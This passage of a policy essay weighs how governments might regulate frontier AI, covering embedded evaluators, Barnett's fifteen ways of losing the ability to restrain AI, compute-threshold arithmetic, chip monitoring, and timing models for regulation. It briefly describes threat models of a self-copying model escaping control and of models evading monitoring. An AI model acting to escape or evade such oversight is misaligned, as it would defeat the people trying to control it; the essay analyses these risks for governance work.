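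Winter and Bullock answer that governments have a terrible record of predicting technology, and that a bad early rule is hard to remove. They doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the overall risk, since authoritarian states would continue their research. They also argue that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, in reply to the claim that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. Ultimately, they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society. They admit that this is almost as rough a guide as the precautionary principle, the idea that people should treat a change as harmful until someone proves it safe.

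Their last argument is political. They write that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance soon, so people who want one should support capacity in the meantime. Bullock similarly argues that supporters of strict rules should still prefer radical optionality to the status quo. These arguments are persuasive as long as the lighter measures don't use up the attention that a stricter law would need.

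The prediction argument is strong against detailed technical standards, such as a law specifying exactly which safety test every model must pass. It's much weaker against a simple power to delay a release while someone investigates, because that requires no forecast of what the model will be able to do. But an agency must be competent to use that power well, so its supporters also have reason to want capacity early.

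### The case against a capable regulator

Free-market critics have the opposite worry, that an agency with 200 AI experts will find reasons to use them. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials generally seek larger budgets, and an agency can more easily justify one if it announces a new danger. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, argues for "permissionless innovation", in which government mostly enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards.

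Winter and Bullock agree that overregulation of nuclear power probably caused many deaths by prolonging air pollution, and they concede that they can't rule out abuse by regulators. But they argue that reporting rules, evaluations and better hiring are weak tools for an overzealous regulator, and that elected officials can restrain such a regulator. They add that if a frightened public suddenly demands regulation, companies may prefer a regulator that understands the technology, because one that doesn't is more likely to impose crude rules.

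The British case can be read either way. After three years and well over £100 million, the institute still can't issue a rule, so its expertise hasn't brought it regulatory power. Yet its letter gave a prime minister grounds for seeking an international agreement, which is roughly how a critic would expect an expert body to create demand for regulation. Whether that counts against the institute depends on whether its warning is right, since an agency that isn't allowed to find problems wouldn't be much use.

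A government might also deliberately misuse its new capacity to punish opponents or entrench itself. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this risk. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over a contract negotiation. But officials might need those powers in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock suggest allowing governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, though someone would first have to develop reliable tests for that.

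### Evaluators inside the companies

Private organisations already have some of the expertise that governments lack. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the staff to resident bank examiners. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

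The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. An American bank examiner works for a public regulator, has a legal right to the bank's records and can start a process that ends in a penalty. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If it found something alarming, it could tell the company and publish what the agreement allows, but it couldn't order the company to act. An assessor that hopes to keep its access may also find it hard to refuse a request for delay.

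Redactions can also remove the most useful part of a report, as Anthropic's did with METR's November estimate of the company's progress.

There are also few such evaluators. METR appears in both companies' arrangements, and governments are trying to hire from the same pool. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help more firms enter the field, and the national accreditation service to certify those that meet its requirements. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public-private partnership to set standards and a market of auditors to check compliance.

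Winter and Bullock welcome private evaluators but argue that they can't replace a competent public office. Someone has to decide which auditors are qualified and stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. A public office could also solve part of the redaction problem by receiving the full report in confidence while the public gets the redacted version. It would need a legal right to the report, a secure place to keep it and staff who could tell whether the evaluators' conclusions were sound.

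## Developments that make later restraint harder

Technical progress can make a rule unenforceable, even for a competent agency with strong legal powers. Suppose Congress caps the size of training runs in 2030, after a disaster and with strong public support. If a few dozen chips in a warehouse are enough to train a dangerous model by then, inspectors will miss most of the people they are meant to stop. A policy window can therefore close for technical reasons while political will is still growing.

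*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose staff have also drafted a treaty against the early creation of superintelligence. Barnett asks whether major governments could still restrict frontier AI development enough if they came to see further development as an unacceptable risk, which is a narrower question than whether to halt AI.

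### The regime Barnett assumes

The answer depends on the restrictions, which Barnett takes from the draft treaty. States would ban training runs above a compute threshold. They would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips went only there. Monitoring devices would check that nobody used the chips for a banned run. States would also restrict research that would make the threshold less effective, such as work on more efficient training, and would let their rivals verify all of these measures.

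People could keep using existing models under the ban, but it would have to begin before anyone trained a model that Barnett calls "catastrophically dangerous". The term covers a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, a model that could substantially help someone build such a model, and any model that someone could modify into either. Barnett doesn't count today's models, but someone who reads "substantially" loosely might, since AI already does part of the research at Anthropic.

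### Fifteen ways to lose the option

| Group | What goes wrong | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments can't find existing chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Governments can't track new chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring | Possible |
| Thresholds | Developers can train one model across many small sites | Difficult |
| Thresholds | Training keeps getting more efficient | Almost impossible |
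| Thresholds | A new method needs far less training, or models gain ability by computing longer on each task | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | Research restrictions fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone releases or steals one | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | A model that can copy itself and find its own computers gets loose | Almost impossible |
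| Politics | Society depends on AI, or the public wants more of it | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence | Possible |
| Politics | States refuse inspections | Possible |
| Politics | Nobody will punish violations | Possible |
| Politics | War, or power spread among more countries | Difficult |

The five developments that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy very easily. Three of the four reversible ones are political. This supports the idea that governments can regain political will more easily than technical control, but the ratings are one researcher's judgement. Rating company influence as reversible seems particularly optimistic, because companies use their influence to protect it.

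Barnett also maps which developments cause or worsen others. Eight of the fifteen could lead directly to someone training a dangerous model, so a government that blocked only one or two of them wouldn't be safe.

Some of these developments reinforce each other. If research restrictions fail, training becomes more efficient, and a developer may be able to train a dangerous model below the threshold. If that model can do AI research, rules aimed at human researchers stop working. A government can track the fairly small number of scientists who advance the frontier and interview them about their work, but that does little to stop software from doing research that makes training more efficient still.

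Distrust can also reinforce itself. When states suspect that a rival can fool the chip monitors, they may refuse to take part in verification. Nobody can then confirm where the rival's chips are, which adds to the suspicion. As a last resort, states could switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but that would also end the ordinary use of AI on those chips, including in hospitals and laboratories. A war between the United States and China would make chips harder to track and inspections harder to negotiate, and would give both sides a military reason to build stronger models.

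### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

If a capability needs C₀ operations today, and better training methods cut the requirement by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. To keep covering it, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by the same factor of 36.

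If training became six times more efficient each year, a run that takes 36,000 chips today would take 1,000 of the same chips in two years and about 28 in four. It's hard to hide a data centre with 36,000 chips, but 28 would fit in a small room. Efficient training also makes untracked chips a bigger problem, because a hidden stock of 1,000 chips becomes more useful every year even if nobody adds to it.

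The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which placed 179 models on a single capability scale using scores from 38 benchmarks. It used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra computation adds when the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. The three families gave annual factors of about 4, 5 and 20. The full range of uncertainty ran from 1 (no progress) to 50, so six is a reasonable middle value but too uncertain for precise planning.

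Other estimates of the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability vary just as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025. It found a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year and forecast about 20-fold for the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold and gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

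| Fall per year | Close to the estimate of | Needed after two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | *International AI Safety Report 2026* (low end) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| 20× | MIRI (forecast) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 60× | MIRI (high end) | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed threshold is badly out of date within about three years. The disagreement about the rate mostly affects how often lawmakers would have to revise it.

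A cap on the size of training runs might also slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken it, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If much of the measured progress came from growing runs, progress should slow when the runs stop growing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also suggests this, since the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate.

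There are decent reasons to doubt this. The 88 percent figure comes from extrapolating experiments of at most 10^18 operations to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and suspects that better data explains much of the progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect probably does little to slow AI systems that improve AI, because companies likely measure their progress every few months, at roughly their current scale. No government has imposed a cap, so nobody has observed what happens to efficiency under one.

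### Capable models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how the company trains its models (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

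Those models therefore fall below the two states' threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it backed California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. At a sixfold annual fall, this tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress.

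On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations, which the word "most" in the disclosure allows. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models, a compute threshold still works for a while.

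OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that developers base limits partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to do things like write code. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building the next model. This combination is probably a better guide to danger, but testing a finished model is too late if the aim is to prevent anyone from training it.

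### Why training is easier to restrict than use

Barnett wants to restrict training because it takes far more hardware than running a model does. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. To control use, a government would have to monitor small clusters too, and either look for forbidden tasks or confirm that the chips ran only approved models.

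The difference matters less for dangers that require a lot of computing power. One copy of a model might be enough to help a terrorist design a pathogen, but replacing the staff of a research laboratory might take thousands of copies running at once. That would require a large cluster, which inspectors have a fair chance of finding. Barnett makes a similar allowance for models that become dangerous only when they compute for a long time, since they may need clusters that governments already monitor.

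A government that discovers a dangerous model can order the developer to delete it but can't verify that every copy is gone. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what is there and comparing the result with a reactor's records, but copying a file leaves the original intact. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on a hand-sized drive. Ordinary training also puts copies on many chips and saves earlier versions. Even an honest developer that deletes every copy the inspectors know about can't prove that no others exist, since an insider or a thief may have taken one before the inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and would respond to the discovery of such a model by monitoring the developer's chips from then on.

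Even that response fails once thousands of people have downloaded a model. For a dangerous model that spreads by itself, Barnett cites a RAND report on measures as extreme as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Barnett doubts that even those would be enough.

### What to do now

Barnett recommends measures much milder than a halt to AI development. Most of the infrastructure for a halt would also help to slow or steer development, but Barnett concedes that comprehensive monitoring is less useful to a government that relies on legal liability or company reports.

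| Recommendation | Useful under almost any policy | Useful mainly for a halt or strict cap |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI capabilities | Mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, whistleblower protection, audits | Permanent inspectors watching for a point at which to stop development |
| Track existing chips | Finding large stockpiles, stopping smuggling | Location devices that a chip needs in order to work, fewer sales to small buyers |
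| Keep chip production concentrated | Knowing who makes advanced chips and where they go | Refusing chipmaking machines to countries unlikely to accept inspections |
| Develop chip monitoring | Research on secure hardware | Devices that tell training from use and withstand attack by a state |
| Diplomacy | Sharing information about risks and capabilities | Exchanging data centre locations to prepare for inspections |

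The first column overlaps heavily with Winter and Bullock's list, so a government could start there without deciding whether it would ever want a halt. The second column involves harder trade-offs. Keeping chip production concentrated, for instance, conflicts with efforts to build factories in more countries so that one war or earthquake can't cut off supply.

### Which trends are measured

Researchers have only poor measurements of how fast training requirements are falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Barnett cites research showing that large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, but that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Chips also spread illegally. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting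 $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Two months later, the American government cleared chip sales to ten Chinese firms.

The evidence on training across scattered sites is weaker. Companies and smaller groups keep publishing methods for it, but that doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model this way without being noticed.

Automated AI research has been partly measured, since METR has estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the more drastic argument that if AI systems could keep improving AI through software alone, hardware limits would no longer prevent a very rapid rise in capability, but this is still a conjecture. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to design its own successor without human help does not exist yet and isn't inevitable. The case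 for urgency depends less on anything researchers have measured than on how close models are to being catastrophically dangerous in Barnett's sense, which nobody has shown for any model.

### Acting before a point nobody can see

A point of no return is the moment after which restraint is no longer possible. Barnett argues that governments probably won't recognise it in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model can do until someone trains it. Barnett therefore recommends acting early rather than waiting for a clear signal.

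Taken alone, this reasoning would justify almost anything. A campaigner could use it to demand a ban on any technology whose dangers are unclear. An opponent of chip monitoring could say that governments should never start monitoring, because nobody will recognise the moment when surveillance becomes permanent.

Suppose the point of no return is equally likely to fall in each of the next ten years, and there is a one in five chance that governments will eventually want to restrain AI and be able to agree on how. A year's delay then has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent chance of removing an option they would have used. If that option might prevent a catastrophe, 2 percent easily justifies a register of large chip clusters but doesn't obviously justify closing an industry. These numbers are invented, but anyone who wants a more drastic measure should have to say which of them is too low. The point of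 no return might also have passed already, in which case acting early achieves nothing, or it might be decades away.

The argument for acting early is strongest where delay does identifiable damage. For example, each year of unrecorded chip sales leaves more chips for inspectors to look for later. The argument is weaker for research restrictions, which would require giving up a good deal now and which nobody yet knows how to verify.

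### Whether better verification could reopen a window

Some of the losses look less permanent if verification improves. A state that now refuses inspections might accept a monitor that could prove a chip wasn't training a large model without revealing what else it was doing. Barnett cites the precedent of the United States and the Soviet Union, which accepted intrusive checks on nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. Untracked chips also wear out, so tracking every new one would slowly shrink the hidden share. But gains in training efficiency make old chips more useful. At a sixfold annual gain, a three-year-old chip can do 216 times as much useful training as when it was new.

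In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work so that outsiders can see how much of it goes into making models more capable. They concede that the basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to confirm a general slowdown, but it may not be enough to verify a ban on large training runs. At a company with 500,000 chips, a 6 percent error is 30,000 chips, which is within Barnett's range for training a frontier model.

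Better monitoring can reopen a policy window that closed because states didn't trust each other or lost track of chips. It probably can't reopen one that closed because a dangerous model spread, since verification can't recover a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It also can't make people forget an efficient training method.

### Who controls the controls

Tools for restraining AI also give power to whoever operates them. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, makes a commercial version of this complaint about the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. He says it would impose costs on smaller developers and help the richest laboratories, whose leading models use about 10^27 operations (reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). A revenue test like the one in the state laws would address much of that objection.

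Barnett suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and promote cloud access instead. That would keep chips in a few large data centres, where inspectors can find them. It would also make universities and start-ups depend on a few cloud companies, some of which build frontier models themselves. The recommendation could therefore increase company influence, which Barnett lists among the threats to restraint.

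Governments could abuse the same tools. Someone may be able to disable a chip that works only while it reports its location, and an official could do this to a newspaper or an opposition party as easily as to a smuggler. If armed forces kept their own data centres outside the inspections, a halt could leave military and intelligence agencies as the only organisations still developing advanced models.

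Two safeguards could make the power to monitor and disable AI chips less dangerous. Engineers could build devices that confirm which country a chip is in without revealing what it is computing, and a treaty could require several governments to agree before anyone switched a chip off. Both are much easier to add before the chips leave the factory, so people who fear this power also have a reason to want them designed before an emergency.

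## Acting now, waiting, or writing conditional rules

Governments would have to adopt chip monitoring, like many other measures for frontier AI, before they know whether they need it. If they wait for better evidence, monitoring may be much harder to introduce. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and scholars now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

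### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge thought that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know what those effects will be and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it fairly easily but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time they do know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge's book, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

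Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and legislators could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

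Collingridge had little faith in prediction, so he recommended decisions that let people discover mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply. Genus and Stirling describe his other advice, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Croy objects that flexibility costs money. Someone in 1908 who couldn't foresee smog also couldn't have said how much to spend on the flexibility to deal with it.

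Croy thinks people can usually predict the future to some degree, and this seems right for AI. METR's measurements give some guide to what next year's models will do, though nobody can say what the models of 2035 will do. A legislator can therefore start from an estimated probability of harm, as long as she remembers that the estimate is rough.

### Option value

Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with better information. A company that puts off building a factory keeps its money if demand collapses. Economists therefore think a company should usually want more than a small expected profit before it commits to an uncertain and irreversible investment.

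For regulation, keeping options open can mean waiting, if a law would be hard to repeal, or acting early, if the harm would be hard to undo. Climate policy has the same tension, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Using a simple climate model, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action does better if people learn slowly and dangerous tipping points may be close.

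Delay doesn't always preserve an option, though. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, cites earlier work holding that a delay is a real option only if the company has a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses and a meaningful decision still to make. A Congress that shelves an AI bill, funds no research and sets no date to reconsider the bill has probably not met those conditions.

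### A two-period example

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance (p = 0.2) that a new technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody regulates it, it does harm worth D = 100 in the second period. A strict rule prevents all of the harm but costs C = 10 in each period it is in force. Everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous at the end of the first period. The probability that the government can still act then is q.

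If the government waits, it pays nothing when the technology turns out to be safe. If the technology is dangerous, the government pays 10 for a rule when it can still act and suffers harm of 100 when it can't. The expected cost is

p[qC + (1 − q)D]

If the government acts now, it pays 10 in the first period. It then keeps the rule and pays another 10 if the technology is dangerous, or repeals the rule if not. The expected cost is C + pC = 12. If repeal succeeds only half the time, the government also has a 40 percent chance of paying 10 for a rule it doesn't need, which raises the expected cost to 16.

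| Choice | Expected cost if q = 0.9 | Expected cost if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3.8 | 14.6 |
| Act now, with certain repeal if safe | 12 | 12 |
| Act now, with repeal half the time | 16 | 16 |

If repeal is certain, waiting is better only if q is above about 0.44. If repeal fails half the time, that threshold falls to about 0.22, so a government that can't easily repeal bad laws has more reason to wait. The size of the harm, D, matters even more. If D were 1,000 instead of 100, with repeal certain, waiting would be better only if q were above about 0.95.

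Much of the disagreement about timing is therefore about q. Barnett's fifteen ways of losing the means to restrain AI are reasons to think q may fall. A hostile president or a powerful industry can also lower it.

A government can also pay to raise q. Suppose q starts at 0.3 and the government spends 2 on inspectors, chip records and draft rules, raising q to 0.9. Waiting then costs 5.8 in total, less than half the cost of acting now. The government could spend up to 8.2 on the same improvement and still come out ahead. Winter and Bullock recommend roughly this strategy, though nobody knows how much a million dollars would raise q.

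All these numbers are invented, and the example leaves out a lot. It has only one government, whose rule works perfectly, and no harm occurs in the first period. The government must choose between a strict rule and none, while most actual proposals lie somewhere between. The example also treats a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as a loss of 10, though many people would accept a larger expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. Perhaps most importantly, it assumes the government learns the truth at a fixed time, whatever it does. Economists who study the timing of AI regulation have mostly disagreed about that assumption.

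### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about the danger of a new technology simply by waiting. Each sector of the economy can switch to the technology, which grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that there won't be one.

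Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology gradually, with the riskiest sectors last. Private companies move too fast because they don't bear all the damage. If the possible damage is large, faster growth in the technology is generally a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the damage grows too.

Their numerical example assumes a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen. If it does, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. It takes this long because people learn slowly, with 20 years without a disaster reducing its estimated chance only from 20 percent to about 8.

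The dates shouldn't be taken very literally. The model requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate (4 percent in the example), so it can't represent the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. It also covers a technology's adoption but not its development, so it leaves out harm that a frontier AI system could do inside the company that trained it.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and often reaches the opposite advice. Officials discover harm by watching people use the technology, so they learn more when more people use it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, may do damage of 4 in each, and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is below 25 percent.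 If officials can watch the first period and then withdraw a harmful system, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 39 percent, because any damage would last only one period.

Gans compares the best rate of early adoption with the best rate if officials learned nothing. In this table, an optimist is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How officials learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
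|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| From laboratory tests | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

Both kinds of learning happen with AI. A laboratory can test whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but it can't easily find out what ten million students will do with a chatbot. Gans's argument is persuasive for the chatbot, but much weaker when the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe, because by then it may be too late to withdraw the model.

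Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add the problem that developers and regulators disagree about the risks. The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm. They find that this generally fails, because a developer who sincerely thinks the danger is small will respond too weakly, and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. They propose that the regulator either permit release or first require a test on a limited group of users, and use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary example of something similar. A limited test doesn't help much if a dangerous model can escape from it.

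*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that can't be scaled back down. People learn about it both by waiting and by scaling it up. The regulator doesn't know how the company developing it learns or how far the company's interests depart from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The limit caps how far the technology can grow in each period, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence arrives. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Training computation is the obvious measure for frontier models, but it becomes less reliable every year.

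### When safety research sets the pace

Delay can also give researchers time to reduce the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to develop AI fast enough that a rival doesn't overtake it. The answer depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

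Gan's example uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without protection, the final model is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a company put all of its computing power into safety research, this reduction would take a little over 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the government will accept a 12-month delay, so the company has 30 months. If safety research were less than about 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, nobody could meet the ceiling without exceeding the accepted delay.

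Gan suggests doing the safety research first and then repeating the normal development path. A company's computing power keeps growing, so if it starts a year late, it can follow its old schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use much of the rest for safety. In one version, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at the lowest research productivity for which the plan meets both its goals, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Under the plan, customers lose about 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's estimate, and someone who starts from 5 percent would find the plan much less attractive.

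Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, models a race in which developers can skip safety work to go faster. If skipping it doubles their speed, regulation improves the outcome only when the chance of disaster is between 50 and 83 percent. Below that range, skipping safety work is better for developers as a group, and above it they choose safety without regulation. But the model includes only developers, and counting harm to everyone else would probably make regulation worthwhile at much lower risks.

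### The case against early rules

Many opponents of early regulation would accept most of this reasoning and still distrust the legislature that has to apply it. Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, describes the dilemma in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018) as the difficulty of putting a genie back in its bottle. He thinks that laws built around worst cases also prevent the best outcomes. People notice an accident, but they rarely notice that a medicine was never invented because a rule made the research too expensive. If he is right, C in the two-period example is much larger than it looks.

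The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows how an early rule can regulate the wrong technology. Record companies feared perfect digital copies, so Congress required digital audio recorders to include a system that blocked copies of copies, and put a levy on the recorders and blank media. The law's definition of a recorder largely left out general-purpose computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, didn't count as a digital audio recorder, partly because it took its music from a computer's hard drive. By then people were copying music mostly in ways that the law didn't cover.

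However, an irrelevant rule is better than one that does serious damage. Computers and MP3 players developed freely because the law didn't cover them. A broader definition might have covered later technology better, but it could also have restricted copying on every personal computer.

China had a similar experience with AI. It issued rules on synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*. A second set of rules, written for generative AI, took effect the following August. Neuillé treats this as a warning about acting first. But nine months is a fairly short time to correct a mistake, and the first rules' requirement to label synthetic content remained sensible.

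A rule aimed at future dangers may do political damage that outlasts it. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that such rules impose paperwork on companies at once, while the public sees no noticeable benefit until later. Advocates also have to describe frightening possibilities to win support, and officials may stop listening if those don't happen soon. Leicht thinks this happened with warnings about AI-designed pathogens, when early evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. California's failed SB 1047 also left an organised opposition that will be quicker to act next time.

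Leicht would have used the attention that followed ChatGPT to build and protect the AI safety institutes. But California passed SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed the stricter bill, so the opposition didn't prevent another law. Leicht concedes that the argument for waiting is less persuasive if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, without smaller accidents first. In that case, a better moment for regulation might never come.

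### The case for early action

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence improves. They compare this to a pandemic. Closing a border works best when only a few people are infected, which is also when officials know least about the disease. A month later they know far more, but the closure may achieve almost nothing.

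Kolt and colleagues expect some AI failures to spread in the same way, because many products depend on a few models and those products connect to each other. If so, the damage from delay compounds, while the cost of early action grows at a steady rate. Suppose a fault does 1 unit of damage in its first month and the monthly damage then doubles, while a precaution costs 5 units a month. After four months the fault has done 15 units of damage and the precaution has cost 20. After eight months the totals are 255 and 40. Officials who wait for conclusive evidence could easily miss the period when the precaution would have been worth most.

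They therefore want regulators to act on incomplete evidence where harm could spread quickly, for instance by tightening safety standards after interim test results. The argument depends on the kind of harm. A flaw in a model that runs hospital software may spread quickly, but a biased hiring tool may do steady damage that a later rule can stop. The economic costs of early action can also compound, since a country that grows more slowly for ten years is permanently poorer than it would have been.

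Experience with other technologies doesn't settle whether to act now, wait, or write conditional rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that societies have managed risks better when they understood what caused the harm, or when the risk came from research rather than from products in wide use. They have done worse with broad, loosely defined capabilities and with risks that depend on how people respond. Frontier AI has several of the features that make risks harder to manage. Dangerous laboratory experiments may be more manageable, which is some reason to start with them.

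### How a conditional rule works

A conditional rule is a compromise between acting now and waiting. Legislators adopt it now, but its obligations begin only when a stated condition is met. Critics of early regulation don't have to accept a burden that may prove unnecessary, and supporters don't have to win a second vote in the middle of a crisis.

A conditional rule has four parts. The trigger is the condition that activates it, and the measurement is how someone finds out whether the condition holds. The obligation is what a company must then do, and enforcement is what happens if the company refuses.

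The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for example to 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan adds that a company at the limit would slow down just enough to avoid exceeding it and move the freed computing power into safety research. The schedule and penalties below are invented to complete the rule.

| Part | Example |
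|---|---|
| Trigger | A company's risk of causing a catastrophe exceeds 1 percent a month |
| Measurement | Outside assessors with access to the company's models estimate the risk every three months |
| Obligation | The company slows development and does more safety research until the estimate is back within the limit |
| Enforcement | A regulator can fine the company, or stop its training runs if it ignores the limit or refuses access |

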